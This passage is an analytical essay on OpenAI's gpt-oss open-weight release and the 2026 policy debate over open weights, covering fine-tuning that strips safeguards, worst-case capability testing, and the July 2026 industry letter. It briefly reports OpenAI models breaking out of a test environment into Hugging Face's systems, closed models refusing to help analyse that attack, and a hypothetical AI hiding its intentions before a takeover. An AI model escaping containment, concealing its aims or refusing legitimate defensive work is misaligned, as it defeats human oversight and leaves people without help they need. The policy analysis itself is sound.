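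For some questions, gpt-oss was harder to replace. CTGT, a company that studies how models work internally, tested whether an American model that learns from a Chinese one also picks up its censorship. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* reports that gpt-oss did not when CTGT distilled a DeepSeek model into it. CTGT said it had heard many vague warnings about such mixtures and wanted to base the discussion on tests that others could check. The experiment needed a capable American model with public weights, and there were fewer of those than Chinese ones, though Google and Meta had published some. CTGT sells its services to companies in regulated industries, which have an interest in a reassuring answer. Here, too, an American model was learning from a Chinese one, the opposite of what Mowshowitz had feared.

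*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared how well families of open models withstand various attacks. It ranked gpt-oss, Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma as the three safest families and gpt-oss-20b as the safest single model. In the gpt-oss, Qwen and Llama families, the larger models were less safe than the smaller ones. Without the release, the researchers could still have compared the other families, but they would have missed the safest model. Other developers can now examine that model to find out why it did best.

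The strongest case for gpt-oss in particular is that OpenAI trained it with methods similar to those it used for its closed reasoning models. One team in OpenAI's red-teaming competition found a weakness in gpt-oss that o4-mini shared, which researchers probably would not have learned from studying Qwen. If results often carry over, outsiders can use gpt-oss to learn something about how OpenAI's other models work, which they could otherwise do only with the company's permission. This is also why the release worried Mowshowitz, since competitors can study the same weights.

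These studies are useful, but none reports a major advance in controlling more powerful AI. Whether together they reduce the risk of catastrophe by one part in 800,000 is a matter of judgement. Someone who thinks outside safety research matters at all may find that easy to believe, provided they also believe the release did not speed up dangerous capabilities by a similar amount.

The case for Greenblatt's other benefit, public awareness, is weaker. Hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT, and gpt-oss could do little they hadn't already seen. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss, and when Mowshowitz collected the reactions to gpt-oss, he headlined them "Already Old News".

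## Whether safety-minded labs should ever release weights

Someone could think gpt-oss did more good than harm and still want safety-minded companies to keep their weights private as a rule. A company that decides case by case has to judge every model correctly, because it can't recall weights it has released. OpenAI's release was a serious challenge to such a rule because the company had withheld the weights of its language models for more than five years, partly for safety reasons, and published gpt-oss only after a kind of test that no other leading open-weight developer had reported.

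### The argument for never releasing

The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.
2. People who have the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. Nobody can put a reliable limit on the danger before release.
4. A careful company that publishes weights makes it more acceptable for careless ones to do the same.
5. Controlled access, such as a hosted service or an agreement with chosen researchers, gives people most of the benefits.

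If all of this is true, a company that publishes weights takes a permanent risk of unknown size, encourages others to do the same, and gains little that it could not have gained more safely. Different people made these points before August 2025, but most of them did not conclude that companies should never release weights.

Hardly anyone disputed that releasing weights is irreversible. Altman said so when he postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued for years that developers lose control of a frontier model once they publish its weights.

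There was also good evidence that people could remove safeguards. Wallace and colleagues cited four papers from 2023 and 2024, including *Shadow Alignment*, as showing that ordinary fine-tuning can do this to any open-weight model. Greenblatt similarly argued in June 2025 that if developers filtered dangerous virology out of the training data, a would-be terrorist could fine-tune the model on the missing material. He still thought filtering might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, mostly by making the model more annoying to use for this purpose.

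The claim that nobody can limit the danger beforehand was more controversial. Greenblatt complained that no public test ruled out Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4 or o3 giving substantial help with weapons, but better tests could in principle resolve this. A commenter on Steven Adler's post about safety testing had raised the harder problem that a model's most capable version does not exist yet when the developer tests it.

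Greenblatt also rejected an argument from precedent. Some people wanted to oppose open releases while the models were still fairly harmless, so that more dangerous ones would be easier to stop later. This assumes that each unopposed release makes the next one easier.

Greenblatt had granted that controlled access could replace much of what open weights offer safety researchers. It is less useful to a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own machines, or to a company that wants a model nobody can withdraw.

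### Absolute opposition and capability thresholds

Ilya Sutskever came closest to saying that safety-minded labs should never release weights when he criticized OpenAI's early openness in 2023. OpenAI's original plan to be open had already drawn objections in 2016, including from Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read by people who worry about AI. In his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander explained that the objectors had expected advanced AI to consist of clever algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model could do what the leading labs do. Developing a frontier model turned out to require enormous computing power as well. Alexander found that less frightening, since most people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one.

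Most of the others drew a line at some level of capability. OpenAI drew it at High capability. Greenblatt's line was higher, since he thought even models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would probably do more good than harm if their weights were public. David Manheim specifically disliked open releases of frontier models. Even Mowshowitz, who called the release of gpt-oss a huge mistake, had hoped for an open model small enough to run on an ordinary phone. He thought this was a compelling use for an open model, and that a smaller model carried less risk of misuse and distillation.

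Someone who accepts open-weight releases only below the High capability threshold, but doesn't trust any test to show whether a model is below it, will end up opposing nearly every release of a strong model.

### What OpenAI conceded and what it contested

When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it agreed with its critics that it could not recall the weights and that attackers could remove the safeguards. The worst-case study depends on both points, since OpenAI would have had little reason to retrain the model as an attacker would if the model could be relied on to keep refusing harmful requests.

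OpenAI disputed the claim that nobody can limit the danger beforehand. It trained a version of gpt-oss to be dangerous, measured the result, and concluded that it was still below the "High" capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework. If that conclusion is right, a company can sometimes show in advance that a release won't cross a given threshold, and a rule against ever releasing weights is too strong.

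The evidence covers only one model and two areas of risk, and it reflects the training methods of 2025. gpt-oss was also a relatively easy case to judge, because it was poor enough at troubleshooting to leave some room for error in the tests. A model that scored just below the risk threshold would leave very little room for error.

Wallace and colleagues did not present the result as permission for all later releases. They warned that even small open models might reach High. If that happened, a developer that applied OpenAI's test honestly would have to withhold those too, unless someone had found a way to stop harmful fine-tuning. It would then behave the same way as a company that never releases weights.

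OpenAI's closed models soon far exceeded anything the study had covered. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's reasoning for releasing the gpt-oss weights could not justify releasing Astra's.

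The study could not test the remaining two premises, which concerned how other companies would react to the release and whether OpenAI could have provided the same benefits without publishing the weights.

### Whether a careful company's release encourages careless ones

On 1 October 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board by email that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, "before Stability or someone else does" (Stability AI is the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion). He thought that such a release would tend to "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and would make fundraising harder for new competitors. The email became public in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduced the passage.

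If Altman was right, a careful company can reduce the number of careless releases by releasing its own model first. OpenAI did not release that model, so his theory went untested. Three years later, gpt-oss offered a rough test, and it does not seem to have discouraged either investors or rivals. Two months after its release, Reflection AI, an American company that develops open models, raised $2 billion, according to the State of AI Report. In February 2026, Lambert wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that all the open models people were discussing now came from China.

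That doesn't show that gpt-oss encouraged Chinese companies either. They had been publishing strong models for months before its release and had their own reasons for continuing. OpenAI had also hoped to set a good precedent with a testing method that others could copy, but few developers have reported using it.

Greenblatt's objection to precedent-setting campaigns was mostly practical. They would draw safety advocates into "big fights" over a demand they did not fully believe in, for a gain that was uncertain and not very important. Open-weight models are popular with several influential groups, so fighting their supporters would also hurt safety advocates politically. He wasn't sure that campaigning against open weights would ever be productive.

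He used "campaigning" to mean things like lobbying politicians, writing op-eds and organising lab staff. He did not object to people saying they thought a release was dangerous. He also wanted them to put pressure on companies that broke their own safety policies, weakened them without a serious public reason, or misled people about the dangers. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's refusal to publish its criteria for High would be a better target for such pressure than the decision to release the weights.

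Precedents may still matter. Someone could agree with Greenblatt that a campaign would be a waste of effort and still think OpenAI had set a bad example.

Mowshowitz thought that less careful companies and their supporters had influenced OpenAI, rather than the reverse. By his account, OpenAI had realised long ago that publishing weights and seeing what happened was irresponsible, and had stopped, but then it "caved under various pressures". People on Twitter mocked the company, people in high places said that America needed to lead in open models, and OpenAI came to feel like the villain "for the wrong reasons". If he is right, even a company that believes in never releasing weights will find that policy hard to keep, because critics punish it for its restraint and hardly anyone gives it credit.

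The timing fits this account, since Altman announced his change of mind days after DeepSeek's success with R1. But the 2022 email shows that he had wanted an open release more than two years before R1, for competitive reasons. The pressure of 2025 may have helped him win an argument inside the company more than it changed his mind. By his own account, not everyone there agreed with him.

### When Greenblatt would oppose a release

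Greenblatt named two abilities that would probably make publishing a model's weights harmful on balance. One is speeding up AI research, for which he suggested a rough threshold of making algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast. At that rate, researchers would find a year's worth of better training methods in eight months. The other is autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to copy itself to new machines, obtain the resources it needs and keep running without human help.

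Both abilities relate to the danger that worries him most, the loss of human control over AI. He also thought the danger from biological weapons would become much greater once models could speed up research into new ones, as opposed to helping amateurs make known ones. He thought open releases would probably be harmful at that point too, though he was less certain of this. However, if researchers had basically solved the problem of keeping AI systems under control, he might favour publishing very capable models, depending on the danger from biological weapons.

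gpt-oss was so far from being able to speed up AI research that Wallace and colleagues had left that area out of their tests. A year later, open models were doing some work of this kind. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had designed a chip to run a very small model built on its own architecture (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). This is an impressive demonstration, but it says little about how much the model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

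Greenblatt thought campaigners mostly didn't need to oppose the release of weights even for models above his thresholds, because he guessed that large companies and governments would not want to release them anyway. He saw two possible exceptions. A developer might underestimate its model's capabilities, or it might profit from giving the model away because it sold a complementary product.

Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that AI models run on, so it benefits from every new model that increases demand for them, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out. In July 2026 it was one of the leading supporters of an industry campaign for open weights.

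### The July 2026 letter

The campaign followed several months of growing worry about open models among American officials and commentators. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with very strong hacking abilities. Some people argued that someone would publish an equally good open model before the world's computer systems were ready. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, called this fearmongering and thought the resulting policies could leave defenders worse prepared. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that the White House had accused Moonshot of stealing American work and that the Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories.

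On 24 July, 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" in an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, according to Willison.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer can no longer control a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace. Their main objection to never releasing weights was that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and puts critical technology in the hands of a few companies. They also said that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

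An incident that same month gave them a good example. OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because of security concerns, so it used open models on its own machines. A supporter of controlled access could reply that companies should give trusted defenders versions that don't refuse. Anthropic already does something like this through Project Glasswing, which lets vetted organisations use its cybersecurity models without receiving the weights. But an organisation that has just been attacked may not have time to apply.

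Hosted models can also become unavailable. Earlier in the summer, a dispute over a security flaw led to export controls that forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Customers who had built products on those models could do nothing, but they would have kept access to an open model they had downloaded. These two episodes are the best evidence against the premise that controlled access provides most of the benefits, at least for users who need to be sure that a model will stay available and do what they ask.

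The letter is weaker on how to prevent harm. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That can be a sensible standard for a hosted model, because the company can respond once harm appears, but people who cause harm with an open-weight model still have it afterwards. The signatories called for rigorous evaluation in general terms, but did not commit to testing what an attacker could turn a model into before they release it. By signing, OpenAI endorsed a weaker standard than the one it had set for itself a year earlier.

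The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique while condemning unlawful copying of closed models. The gpt-oss licence permits distillation, so the letter supports the use of gpt-oss that Mowshowitz had feared most.

### Anthropic's refusal to sign

Anthropic was the only leading American lab that did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

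Amodei's main worry was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether the weights were public, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. His second worry was that models would be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or would not behave as their developers intend. He thought open models could be riskier than closed ones in these respects, because their use is hard to restrict or monitor and nobody can withdraw them. But he thought forbidding legitimate American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be among them.

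Amodei instead proposed tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

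He agreed with the signatories that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample was biology. A capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, but developing and distributing a defence takes years even when things go well.

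Amodei does not rule out releasing weights. He wrote that whether open models pose a greater risk, and whether developers can reduce it, should be settled by testing "rather than be decided in advance". He also mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which he thought might make open models safer.

Even if open and closed models face the same test, a rule that no dangerous model may be released without effective safeguards would stop many more open releases, because only the developer of a closed model can keep its safeguards in place. Much also depends on what happens to a model that fails the test, which Amodei did not say. Alexander found the statement ambiguous for a similar reason. He wrote that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so support for open models without dangerous capabilities might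 soon apply to very few frontier models.

Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, said Anthropic was using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield companies like his from competition but said this had never been his goal. Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Google also make their money from closed models and they signed the letter. The letter also didn't divide people neatly by how much they worried about AI. On 28 July, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were both among the signatories of a separate letter asking the US government to support ways to slow automated AI development.

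### Why most safety organisations stayed neutral

Some supporters of open weights suspected that the AI safety movement was behind the calls for restrictions. In his August essay, Alexander replied that most safety organisations had "remained quietly neutral". He knew of none that had made opposing open weights a centrepiece of its activism, though he said he might have missed one. He added that a few had proposed policies incompatible with open models, but regarded this as an unfortunate side effect. His account is one informed person's impression, but it fits Greenblatt's advice from the year before.

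Alexander was neutral too. He expected open weights to become untenable eventually but didn't want to use political capital to end them sooner. In his view, governments hate preparing for disasters but overreact as soon as a small one happens, so safety advocates should save their effort for dangers that come without early warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it is ready. He thought criminals using open models to hack people would provide plenty of warning, and governments would step in after some companies lost billions of dollars.

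He made the same argument about biological attacks. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median death toll of the attacks by non-state groups listed on Wikipedia is zero. Before AI makes such people a thousand times more effective, he argued, it will make them twice as effective, and an attack that kills two people instead of one would be enough to make governments panic. He thought the best counterargument was that such attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there might be no attempt between the time AI makes attackers slightly more effective and the time it makes them far more effective.

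This counterargument is stronger because releasing weights is irreversible. A ban after the first attack would not remove the copies people already had. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the models in circulation by then can't yet help with something much worse. The median death toll is not very reassuring either, because most of the danger Greenblatt estimated came from rare pandemics, so it can be very large even if nearly every attack fails.

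Alexander found the risk of losing control of AI less worrying because open models, by his estimate, trailed closed ones by about six months. If companies managed to make their closed models safe, those models could help people prepare during the six months before equally capable open ones arrived.

Other writers have looked at a similar gap and drawn the opposite conclusion. In early 2026 they complained that well-known forecasts of AI risk, including Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, hardly discussed open models. The defences in such forecasts usually depend on training a model to behave well, monitoring its users or denying access to dangerous people, and none of these works once the weights are public. They thought a few months was far too little time to prepare, and feared that governments might end up relying on worldwide surveillance of people who use AI. But they also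 valued open models as a check on the power of a few companies, and did not want governments to restrict these models yet.

Even some people who thought the danger was widely underestimated did not say that nobody should release weights. They disagreed with Alexander mainly about whether a useful warning would come before a catastrophe.

### OpenAI's open models since gpt-oss

OpenAI does not appear to have released another general-purpose open-weight language model since gpt-oss, though it has released narrower ones. The gpt-oss-safeguard models only classify content. In 2026 OpenAI added a model that finds personal information in text so that people can remove it on their own machines, according to LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026).

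In April 2026, OpenAI still called gpt-oss-120b its most advanced open model on its Hugging Face page. In August, its help site recommended the original gpt-oss models for chat and for building agents. The announcements in OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* from 21 October to 10 November 2026 include GPT-6.1 Terra, a new image generator and a cybersecurity model, but no open-weight release.

OpenAI's safety policy could explain the lack of a successor. The company had treated its best closed models as High in biology since the summer of 2025, so an open model much stronger than gpt-oss might well have reached High too. But OpenAI might equally have had little commercial reason to give away a better model, especially while preparing to go public. It signed a letter praising open weights a year after releasing its last general-purpose open model, but one release in seven years is not much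 evidence of a settled policy of publishing weights.

### How much gpt-oss influenced the debate

Most of the 2026 argument over open weights had causes other than gpt-oss. Axios reported that Kimi K3 had prompted the July letter, at a time when the government was considering action against Chinese models. Willison also connected the letter with the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, which showed how quickly the government could restrict a model on security grounds. The government had already promised to support American open models in the AI Action Plan, two weeks before gpt-oss was released.

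The influence of gpt-oss is easier to document in technical work. Chinese developers trained models on its answers and adopted one of its design features. Later guidance for open-weight developers recommends the kind of worst-case fine-tuning that OpenAI did.

Having published gpt-oss plausibly made it easier for OpenAI to sign the letter, since a company with no recent open model would have looked odd defending open models. But OpenAI was not on the original list of signatories and joined the same weekend as Google, which suggests it was responding at least partly to the rest of the industry.

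If gpt-oss had made careless releases more acceptable, a developer might have cited it as a reason to publish a dangerous model, or an official might have cited it as a reason to demand fewer precautions. Neither the July letter nor the main text of Amodei's reply mentions gpt-oss. Companies don't always explain what persuaded them, so the release may have had an unrecorded effect. But the Chinese companies whose models started the 2026 argument were publishing weights before OpenAI resumed doing so, and they would probably have continued even if it hadn't.
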